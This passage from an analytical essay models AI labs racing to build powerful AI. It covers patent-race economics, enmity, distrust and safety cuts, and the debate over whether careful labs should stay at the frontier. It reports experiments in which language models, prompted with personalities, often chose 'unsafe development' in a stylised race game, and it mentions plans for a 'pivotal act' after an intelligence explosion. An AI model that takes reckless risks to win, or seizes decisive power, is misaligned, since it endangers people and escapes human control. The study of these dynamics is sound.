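A more serious qualification is that the comparison is unit for unit. In the timed race, a large enough consumer benefit can raise effort as much as caring who wins does, although no consumer benefit is large enough to matter in the contest that somebody is sure to win. At a discount rate of 5%, a users' gain of about 126 would speed up the two labs as much as a feared loss of 60 does. At 1%, the gain would have to be about 638. Somebody who thinks AI will end most disease might well put the users' gain that high, and would then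 have a strong reason to hurry even without caring who wins.

### Two forces in a patent race

Economists call these forces the "profit incentive" and the "competitive threat". In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) argued that the outcome of a technological competition, whether between firms or countries, depends on both. As Doraszelski explains the terms, the profit incentive is how hard a firm would work if its rival were doing nothing, and the competitive threat is how hard it would work if its rival were about to succeed.

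Both follow from the condition for Alder's success rate. If h_j is zero, the stake drops out and only W matters. If h_j is very large, the condition approaches c′(h_i) = W − L, so only the stake matters. The table gives Alder's best success rate in the worked case, with a discount rate of 5%.

| What Alder counts | Birch idle | Both labs alike | Birch about to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 6.2% | 7.7% | 10% |
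| Profit and a users' gain of 60, whoever wins | 8.6% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Profit and a loss of 60 if Birch wins | 6.2% | 10.5% | 16% |

Caring who wins raises the competitive threat without changing the profit incentive, whereas valuing consumers does the opposite. A lab that cares who wins but doesn't value consumers works no harder than a profit-seeker when it has no rival, as one would expect if its people would prefer that nobody rushed.

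The two motives also change how Alder responds when Birch speeds up. Doraszelski shows that firms' efforts reinforce each other only if losing (L) is worth less than playing on (V), and that the response is stronger the further L is below V. In the worked case, if Birch raises its success rate by one percentage point, a profit-seeking Alder raises its own by 0.11 points and an Alder that fears Birch raises its own by 0.21. A consumer-minded Alder raises its rate by only 0.04 points, because Birch's success would give users most of what Alder wants for them.

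If the users' gain were above 100, L would exceed V and Alder's reaction would reverse, so it would ease off when Birch sped up. Doraszelski calls this a waiting game, as opposed to a "preemption game" in which each firm tries to get in before the other. In his example, each firm chooses a success rate of about 17% a year when the winner takes everything, but only about 7% when the loser can copy the discovery at once and earn just as much. The prize for winning is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the loser's position. For a lab that cares who wins, losing is worse than getting nothing, which puts it at the opposite extreme from firms that can copy the winner.

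Because of these reactions, the motive also affects labs that don't have it. If only Alder fears losing, its success rate rises to 9.9%, and the purely profit-seeking Birch's rises from 7.7% to 7.9%. Birch speeds up in this race because it has less time left to win, whereas in the contest that somebody was sure to win, it spent a little less when Alder spent more. Both effects are small, and their direction depends on the kind of race, so a lab can't count on discouraging its rival by spending more.

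If both labs fear AI no matter who builds it, their stake in winning is unchanged and the timed race slows down. When both expect a loss of 60 whoever wins, each lab's success rate drops from 7.7% to 5.7%. When each expects that loss only if the other lab wins, the rate rises to 10.5%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that care only about profit and face a shared risk of disaster when the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research. They remark that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms also weighed society's losses from a disaster. That holds if the disaster strikes both firms alike and is equally bad whoever causes it, but it doesn't follow for a lab that expects disaster mainly from its rival.

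### Quitting does not remove the fear

A firm that wants only money can protect itself by leaving a race it is likely to lose. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses an extreme case in which firms can only stay in or drop out, and can't vary how intensively they work. If both firms would lose money by staying in until one made the discovery, even a tiny head start is enough to make the follower drop out.

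A lab that fears its rival has no such escape. If Alder quits, Birch can still win, and Alder then suffers the loss D. Jehiel and colleagues made the same assumption about countries bidding for a nuclear arsenal. They wrote that buyers cannot "escape to the moon", so a country that stays out of the sale must still live alongside whoever buys the weapons.

To see how this affects the decision to stay, suppose that just staying in the race costs Alder 8 a year, on top of its other costs. Birch's success rate (h_j) is 10% and the discount rate (r) is 5%. If Alder quits, it saves all its costs and waits for Birch to win. Discounted for the wait, Birch's victory is worth L × h_j/(r + h_j) to Alder, or two-thirds of L.

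| What Alder counts | Value of staying | Value of quitting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | −11.7 | 0 | Quit |
| Profit and a users' gain of 60, whoever wins | 37.1 | 40 | Quit |
| Profit and a loss of 60 if Birch wins | −33.7 | −40 | Stay |

The consumer-minded lab is content to leave the race, since Birch will look after the users. The lab that fears a Birch win stays in, although it would be better off if the technology had never been possible. To an outsider, it would look odd for a company to keep losing money in a race it expects to regret.

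The general rule is that Alder should stay if some success rate h_i satisfies

h_i(W + D × h_j/(r + h_j)) > c(h_i) + F,

where W is the profit from winning and F is the yearly cost of remaining. The feared loss works like an addition to the prize, and the addition is larger when Birch is closer to winning. For a users' gain B, the corresponding addition is B × r/(r + h_j), which gets smaller as Birch gets closer. So a strong rival is a reason for the consumer-minded lab to leave and for the frightened one to remain.

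But the table assumes that Birch carries on at the same speed after Alder leaves. If Birch slowed down and its success rate fell to 6%, its victory would be further off and quitting would be worth −32.7, slightly better than staying. Alder's presence in the race would then have been causing part of the danger it stayed to prevent. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) found something similar in a market where one buyer's purchase harms the others. Some buyers do best by staying out, even though they still suffer the harm. A lab that wants to justify staying therefore has to consider how its rivals would behave without it, as well as how bad their victory would be.

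The motive also affects what a lab will pay for people and equipment. In the sale that Jehiel and colleagues design, the winning buyer pays what the object is worth to it plus its "worst fear", the harm it would suffer if the seller gave the object to the rival it most dreads. If a supplier had one supercomputer worth 100 to Alder, and Alder would lose 60 if Birch got it, the supplier could charge Alder nearly 160. The economists suggest that superstars' pay works similarly, because hiring a star also keeps the star from a competitor. The pay rise that OpenAI gave its founding team in 2015 fits this account, but it fits an ordinary fear of losing good staff equally well.

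### What changes with a third lab

With more than two labs, L no longer has a single value, because a lab may dread one rival's victory and not mind another's. Its effort then depends on which rival is likely to win if it doesn't.

Suppose a third lab, Cedar, joins the race. Alder and Cedar are both careful and half trust each other. Each values its own win at 100, the other's at 50 and Birch's at nothing. Birch values its own win at 100 and doesn't care who wins otherwise. Linster worked out this case for Tullock's contest, and Klose and Kovenock report the solution. With these numbers, Alder and Cedar spend about 16 each and Birch about 24, and Birch wins 43% of the time. If Alder and Cedar placed no value on each other's wins, all three labs would spend about 22 and each would win a third of the time. Trust between the careful labs lowers total spending, but it also helps Birch, because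 each careful lab relies partly on the other to beat it.

When the biggest spender wins for certain, one careful lab may even leave the other to compete with Birch alone. Both want Birch beaten, but each would rather the other paid for it. In one equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, either Alder or Cedar stays out entirely while the other competes with Birch, which then wins half the time. The lab that stays out has an expected payoff of 25, and the one that competes has an expected payoff of zero.

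Klose and Kovenock's main result is that two strongly opposed competitors can drive a moderate out of a contest. Suppose two labs have opposite ideas about AI and both could tolerate a third, moderate lab. Each opposed lab values its own win at 100, the moderate's at 50 and its opponent's at 25. The moderate values its own win at 100 and either of the others' at 50. In Tullock's contest, the moderate wins one time in five. If the biggest spender always wins, the moderate spends nothing and never wins, even though its victory would give the three labs the most total value. The opposed labs are so keen to stop each other that they spend more than the moderate is willing to. This remains true if more moderates join.

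These conclusions depend on the rules of the contest and on how strong the preferences are. In *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (2015), Klose and Kovenock show that when players care only a little about who else wins, just two of them compete, as in the standard result. Strong preferences can overturn standard results about who competes and what payoffs they can expect. AI development probably lies between the two kinds of contest, since spending matters a lot but luck and talent matter too.

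### A lab that counts everybody's gains

A public body that cares about everyone equally is the clearest opposite of a lab that cares who wins. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) models a patent race in which a public firm that tries to maximise society's welfare replaces one of two private firms. When two private firms race for a prize that only one can have, they spend too much, because each counts its own chance of winning as a gain and ignores that it comes at the other's expense. With the public firm in the race, both firms invest less than two private firms would. The innovation takes longer to arrive, but society is better off because the reduction in wasted effort outweighs the loss from waiting.

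The reason is the stake, which is zero for the public firm because it values its rival's discovery as much as its own (W equals L). It still wants the discovery soon, but it doesn't need to make it itself. In the worked case, with a discount rate of 5%, a public lab would choose a success rate of 5.2%, and its private rival would lower its own from 7.7% to 7.3%. The expected wait would rise from 6.5 years to 8, while the total value of the race, after both labs' costs, would rise from 46.5 to 48.4. If the public lab also counted a users' gain of 60, its success rate would be 6.8%, still below a profit-seeker's.

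If that public lab, without the users' gain, believes that its rival's victory would do harm worth 60, its success rate rises to 7.6% and the private firm's returns to 7.7%. In this example, moderate distrust is enough to make an organisation devoted to the public good race about as hard as a company that wants only profit. Some of the extra effort may be worthwhile if the distrust is justified, because it makes a harmful outcome less likely. If the distrust is mistaken, the extra effort is the kind of waste that Delbono and Denicolò's public firm was supposed to prevent.

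### When users gain more from one lab than another

So far the users' gain has been the same whoever wins. But a lab that values consumers may expect them to gain more from its own success, since most companies think their own product is better. Suppose Alder and Birch each believe that users would gain 60 if their own lab succeeds and 40 if the other does. The difference of 20 adds to each lab's stake in winning. In the contest that somebody is sure to win, each lab then spends 30 instead of 25. In the timed race, at a discount rate of 5%, each lab's success rate rises to 10%, which is 30% above the profit-seekers' rate. That increase is closer to the 37% from the feared loss than to the 19% from a gain that users get either way.

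If each lab believed that the other's product would do users no good, effort would rise by 54%, more than it does from the feared loss. So valuing consumers is a mild motive only for a lab with a fair opinion of its rivals. A lab that talks about curing disease can be as determined to win as one that talks about preventing catastrophe, if it is convinced that nobody else will do the job properly.

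A lab's budget also limits how much fear can raise its spending. In these examples, a lab can raise capital by promising investors a share of the profit of 100, but avoiding the loss of 60 by beating Birch brings in no money for Alder. Unless its backers share its fear, Alder may want to spend 40 but be able to raise only 25. Klose and Kovenock note that a tight enough budget for one of the extreme players may improve a moderate's chance of winning. But a lab that has run out of money could still go faster by cutting back on safety work.

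## What happens to safety when each lab fears the others' victory?

A lab that badly wants to win has reason to spend more, but also to cut back on safety work. The best-known model of this choice is by Armstrong and colleagues, who wrote it in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

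The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by rising from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 3, dropping them gains only a third as much as that rise would.

As before, a team with enmity e values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. Suppose Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by an amount Δ, and both know it. If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to Birch. Letting Alder win is worth (1 − e)s. Birch accepts defeat if that is at least as good, which means

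s ≤ Δ/e.

Alder therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety at which Birch won't try to overtake. If Alder's lead is larger than e, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, Alder can be completely safe. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.8, Alder's safety drops to 0.25, so it wins the race but has a three in four chance of causing a disaster.

The teams may know less than this. If none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

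s = µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability, the balance is s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), so weaker teams take bigger risks. In both cases, a result above 1 means complete safety. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
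| Two teams, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Five teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| Five teams, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Raising enmity makes every case in the table more dangerous, because a team that minds losing more will give up more safety to avoid it. The 44% for two fairly friendly teams looks high, but it would only fall to about 33% if they had almost no enmity. Their scores would then be so close together that a team could overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety, so cutting would remain tempting even though the team would gain little by winning. With no enmity at all, the teams could agree to be completely safe, so the zero-enmity column is a poor guide to labs that barely mind losing.

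More teams usually mean more danger too. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. When everybody knows, the danger rises because a larger field leaves a smaller gap between the best two teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 3 and enmity at 0.2, the risk is 5.3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

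Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the usual conclusion with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. These results support the worry that each new lab, even a careful one, adds to the danger.

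Teams that know more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, µ is 3 and enmity is 0.8. The risk is zero if neither team knows its own capability, 12% if each knows only its own, and 24% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. A team that also knows its rival's capability takes risks whenever the two are close, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm caused by the spread of true information.

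### When the better team can lose

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to two assumptions behind this result. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. The other is that only the winner can cause a disaster.

The published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker side a chance of winning. Performance is still capability minus safety, but a side's chance of winning now rises smoothly with its performance lead, at a rate set by a parameter called decisiveness (m). If m is 1, a side with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time. If m is 6, the same lead wins 95% of the time, and a lead of 0.1 wins 65%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the side with the higher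 performance always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners helps a competitor only if it is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and safer below that. Openness is safer in less decisive races because two sides compete less when they can see they are far apart, and have less to gain from a small cut in safety when they can see they are close.

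The case for secrecy is weak in this example even when the best performer always wins, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49.5% chance of disaster whether the two sides know each other's capabilities or only their own. Both groups of researchers agree that the race is safest when neither side knows even its own capability, but AI labs can't arrange that because they test their models as they build them.

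Emery and colleagues suggest that a race to powerful AI would be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if it depended on finding a new algorithm. The labs' enormous spending on computing power suggests they expect scale to matter a great deal, but they also compete on research, so it's hard to say which case describes their race.

The race is more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. Each side's caution still slows it down just as much, but only part of the resulting safety depends on that side. Suppose neither side knows its capability and both contribute equally to overall safety. Except where both would choose complete safety anyway, they choose 55% as much safety at an enmity of 0.9 as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster, and 90% as much at an enmity of 0.2. The assumption that the loser can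 cause a disaster seems to suit AI, because several labs release powerful models at about the same time, and a model released second can still do harm.

### The laggard that won't give up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extends the race over several periods. Two states learn about a dangerous technology, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

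In the safest equilibrium of this race, more enmity never makes a disaster less likely. But whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

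In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when teams are close together and know it. Stafford's model gives a different result because its states can catch up by learning, while the teams in Armstrong's model have fixed capabilities and can catch up only by cutting corners on safety. Real labs both learn and cut corners, and one that is a few months behind could respond either way.

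Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back from using their most powerful version while each use carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If safety research cuts that risk below about 17%, both always use it, and the total danger can rise. At higher enmity, the states would probably have used it anyway, so the research is more likely to help. This is a problem for a safety-motivated lab that hopes to reduce danger by sharing its methods. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that such a lab should stop, but they suggest that researchers might sometimes wait until a method reduces the risk substantially.

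A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has its own reason to hurry. It may deploy something riskier itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, even if it doesn't care about glory or market share.

### Distrust works like enmity

None of the labs described so far cares about safety more than its rivals do. Suppose Alder has no enmity toward Birch but suspects that Birch's precautions are worse than they look. Alder believes that a project that is safe by Birch's standards still has a chance q of ending in disaster. Alder therefore values Birch's victory at (1 − q)s, whereas a team with enmity e would value it at (1 − e)s. If q equals e, the two values are the same, and Alder will cut its own safety as much as the hostile team would.

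A safety-motivated lab wants to win because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, but wanting to win makes it less careful. If two labs each suspect the other of being less careful, both cut corners, and each can point to the other's behaviour as a good reason for its suspicion.

The obvious objection is that such a lab would also be especially anxious not to cause a disaster itself. The model can include this. Let k be the difference in value between a safe win of one's own and a disaster, which was 1 in the original model. A lab that thinks disaster is twice as bad has a k of 2. If it has an ordinary rivalry of e and a suspicion of q, it behaves like a lab in the original model whose enmity is

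q + (1 − q)e/k.

Fear of disaster divides the ordinary rivalry by k, because beating Birch matters less to Alder when a disaster would be worse. It does not change the suspicion about which lab is more likely to cause a disaster, because a worse disaster makes Alder more anxious about Birch's mistakes as well as its own.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, µ is 1, and each has an ordinary rivalry of 0.5, perhaps for commercial reasons. The last column assumes their suspicions are mistaken. If the suspicions were correct, the danger would be greater.

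| What both labs feel | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 0.50 | 42% |
| Rivalry, and disaster is twice as bad | 0.25 | 23% |
| The same, with a suspicion of 20% | 0.40 | 35% |
| The same, with a suspicion of 50% | 0.63 | 49% |
| Rivalry, disaster is ten times as bad, and a suspicion of 50% | 0.53 | 43% |

Fear of disaster wins when the suspicion is mild. In general, the safety-motivated labs take more care than the purely commercial ones if

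q < e(k − 1)/(k − e).

With a rivalry of 0.5, these labs are more careful than the commercial ones only if their suspicion is below 33% when disaster is twice as bad, or below 47% when it is ten times as bad. Once suspicion reaches 50%, no fear of disaster, however great, makes them as careful as the commercial labs. A lab with no commercial rivalry has none for its fear to reduce, so its effective enmity equals its suspicion. It would still be safer than the commercial labs if that suspicion were below 50%.

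The effect of enmity also depends on which lab is behind. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level to discourage the laggard, so its choice depends on the laggard's enmity. A commercial Birch with a lead of 0.2 could maintain a safety level of 0.4 against another commercial lab, but against an Alder with an effective enmity of 0.63, it has to drop to about 0.32. Alder's refusal to accept defeat therefore makes Birch more reckless, which is what Alder was worried about. If Alder were ahead of a commercial Birch, its suspicion would not lower its own safety level in this way.

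These figures depend on a lab knowing its own safety level and being uncertain only about its rival's. A lab that doubted its own precautions as much as Birch's would not have this reason to beat Birch. The comparison also covers only how labs choose precautions during a race that somebody will win. It doesn't count any good a lab might do by winning if it really is more careful.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arrives at a similar irony from the question of when to launch. Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever launches it successfully, launching costs I, and a disaster costs both sides D. The chance of success is π if a lab launches and π′ if its rival does. Launching first is then better than letting the rival launch by

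πV − I + D(π − π′).

If the labs are equally safe, the last term disappears, just as a shared risk of disaster dropped out of the stake. Suppose launching lowers a lab's payoff by 10, a disaster lowers it by 50, and each lab has an 80% chance of success. Each lab will launch once the prize exceeds 12.5, even though its expected payoff from launching is negative until the prize exceeds 25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Increasing the loss from a disaster to 100 raises the upper value to 37.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5.

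If a lab thinks its rival has only a 70% chance of success, its threshold for launching drops to 6.25, or to zero if the loss from disaster would be 100. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap", in which a lab launches sooner the more it fears catastrophe.

Fear of disaster never makes a lab more careful in Tan's model, but it does in the extended version of Armstrong's, as long as suspicion is mild. Armstrong's teams can reduce their own chance of causing a disaster by taking more precautions. In Tan's model, waiting cannot make the world safer because a rival will launch now if the lab doesn't. This assumption is a strict form of the claim that AI "is coming regardless", and it is plausible only in the last moments of a race. If the rival would also wait, both labs could use the time for safety research.

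Tan offers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples, citing their leaders' arguments that their labs are safer than their rivals. Those arguments show that the belief exists, but not that it made anyone launch earlier. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, which is a counterexample, at least for a model that its makers did not think could end the race.

### People and chatbots in a laboratory race

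Experimental evidence on these models is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two people play rival companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development moves it one and a half steps and earns it more money immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units of play money, or the two split the prize if they tie.

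Only the winner risks a setback, which would make it lose everything it earned. The more often it chose unsafe development, the higher the risk. If it was unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Both predictions they had registered in advance failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

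People took more risks in the 10% treatment, which was added later, than in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion both show more risk-taking.) So people responded to danger, but not to the difference between a large danger and a very large one.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player had been safe and the race was about level, the odds that the player would next choose unsafe development were about 80% higher if the opponent had just been unsafe. This fits the fear that carelessness spreads from one lab to another, but it is an association the researchers found by searching the data afterwards, and both players' choices depend on everything that has already happened in the race.

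The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had both just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The effect also reversed after a player's own unsafe choice. In a simpler analysis that didn't let the effect of a lead depend on previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less careful. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe choices put players ahead, so leaders are often players who were already taking risks.

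*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

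The models responded differently to falling behind. Relative position best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, while the opponent's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described it as a keen risk-taker, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position, unless the prompt gave it a personality.

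Those descriptions affected choices far more than position did. Changing the prompt from the most cautious character to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So a developer's instructions could matter more than the competition when AI agents make such choices, at least in a game like this.

But it is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not include this one, and they may have done better. The researchers call their findings exploratory.

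Both experiments are about the fear of falling behind, and neither tests concern about who wins. The players had no reason to think one rival would be a worse winner than another. If a rival won, they lost only the prize, and a rival's setback did them no harm. The experiments varied how risky it was to win, but not the value of losing. A test of the motive would have to make the loser's payment depend on which rival won, and make a disaster costly to both. Researchers could then see whether people who distrust their opponent take fewer precautions, and whether raising the cost of disaster stops them from doing so.

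## When does staying at the frontier lower the total risk?

A careful lab that joins a race reduces risk if it wins in place of a careless one, but adds risk by giving the other labs another competitor. Joining lowers the total risk only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose Birch would lead if Alder did not exist, and the risk of catastrophe with Birch in the lead is p_r. Alder joins the race and gets a chance δ of leading instead, with a risk of p_o. The extra competition adds ε to the risk, whichever lab leads. Alder's presence therefore changes the total risk from p_r to

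δp_o + (1 − δ)p_r + ε,

which is a net reduction of

δ(p_r − p_o) − ε.

Suppose δ is 0.3, p_r is 20% and p_o is 10%. Alder lowers the risk by 3 percentage points before counting the extra competition. If ε is 1 point, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%. If ε is 5 points, it rises to 22%, and Alder should have stayed out. The break-even value of ε is 3 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real lab.

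Alder's carefulness reduces risk only in the 30% of cases where it leads, while the extra competition adds risk in every case. If that added risk, ε, were above 6 points, even a perfectly safe Alder would do net harm.

A lab that is already at the frontier has to compare staying with leaving now. Some of the harm it did by entering may be permanent, because rivals that sped up won't necessarily slow down when it leaves. So a lab that should never have entered might still be right to stay.

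### If nobody knows how to build it safely

Some critics of the careful labs dispute that p_r and p_o differ much. They think nobody yet knows how to make an AI safe if it is far smarter than people, so it hardly matters who builds one first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic "great" if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

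Let h be the chance that no lab can make AI safe, in which case catastrophe is certain whoever leads. Otherwise, the risk is 20% if Birch leads and 10% if Alder leads, as before.

| Chance that no lab can do it safely (h) | Risk if Birch leads | Risk if Alder leads | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 3 points |
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 92% | 91% | 0.3 points |

In the last row, Alder's victory is barely better than Birch's, and a very slight increase in competition cancels the benefit.

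But the table is unfair to Alder if competition does harm only by making labs careless. Carelessness adds no risk when failure is already certain, so ε would shrink in proportion to the benefit and the conclusion would stay the same. Pessimism is a reason against racing mainly because a faster race leaves people less time to stop it. If no lab can build a safe superintelligence, people have to discover this and agree to stop before anyone finishes.

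A lab's record with present models is evidence of how careful it is, but only weak evidence about h. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but credits it with models that are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning roughly that they misbehave less in ordinary ways. Even if this is true, good behaviour in a model that people can check doesn't show that anyone could control a model whose behaviour people can't check.

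### Spending a lead on safety

A lab could also use a lead to make its own AI safer. Scott Alexander, an essayist with many readers in AI safety, defended a plan of this kind in "Against SURA" (October 2026). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes the plan but explains it clearly in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under the plan, the careful companies race now to get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause, or the leader pauses alone if it is the only careful one. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up.

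The plan uses the lead to reduce p_o, so the length of the lead matters as well as the chance of getting one. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes a more modest version of the case, arguing that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more during training and by delaying when something looks risky. Both are costly, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, although he says his views are independent of the company.

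CA23 objects that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. To see how much this matters, suppose that a year of concentrated safety work would cut Alder's risk from 20% to 10%, and that shorter periods would reduce it proportionally. Alder's chance of leading is still 30%.

| Alder's lead | Alder's risk after spending it | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18.9% | 0.3 points |
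| 3 months | 16.8% | 1.0 points |
| 6 months | 14.1% | 1.8 points |
| 12 months | 10.0% | 3.0 points |

With a month's lead, the plan achieves about a ninth of what it would with a year's. It could still work if AI did the safety research, because AI might do many months of human work in one. But similar AI could help Birch catch up and shorten the lead. Alder might also have been more careful than Birch before the pause, in which case the table understates the gap between them.

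A lead won now also has to last until it is needed. Decker himself sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a company that races today intensifies competition long before it can use its lead for safety, and it could lose the lead in the meantime.

The plan also has to deal with Birch after the pause, since Birch may be only days from finishing a dangerous AI when Alder releases its safe one. According to CA23, Anthropic would complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", the field's term for a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Such a step could itself be frightening, because a company able to stop all its rivals would have the kind of power that OpenAI's founders feared in DeepMind. Without a pivotal act, p_o has to include the chance that Birch causes a catastrophe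 after Alder has won. In the plan's defence, CA23 notes that it is one of very few fully laid-out plans for lasting safety.

### The cost of one more competitor

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that ε is large. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before writing the letter. According to the letter, Anthropic has sped up the race in three ways. It has advanced the frontier, its models' outputs have helped Chinese developers train their own models (distillation), and it has pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI.

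A lab's strategy affects how much competition it adds. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. Following the leaders closely gives them some reason to hurry, and overtaking them probably gives them more.

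Zarkesh's testimony is informed by working inside the company and later talking to employees at other labs. But nobody at Anthropic could observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had not existed, and the letter doesn't estimate the size of the effect. A large effect would clearly matter, but whether other evidence supports the claim is a separate question.

One way to judge ε is to convert it into time. Suppose that ordinary safety research across the field reduces the risk from any leader by a tenth each year. If Alder's absence would delay the finish by a year and a half, Birch's risk would fall from 20% to about 17%, the same as with Alder in the race. Under these assumptions, a careful lab lowers the total risk by staying only if its presence brings the finish forward by less than about 18 months, which may well be true of one competitor among several. The threshold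 would be lower if safety research were progressing faster or Alder were only slightly more careful than Birch.

Vitalik raises a different problem, which is that every lab can make the same calculation in its own favour. He quotes Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, like violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric weapons, like logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Racing is at best symmetric, and it may favour careless labs because they do less safety work.

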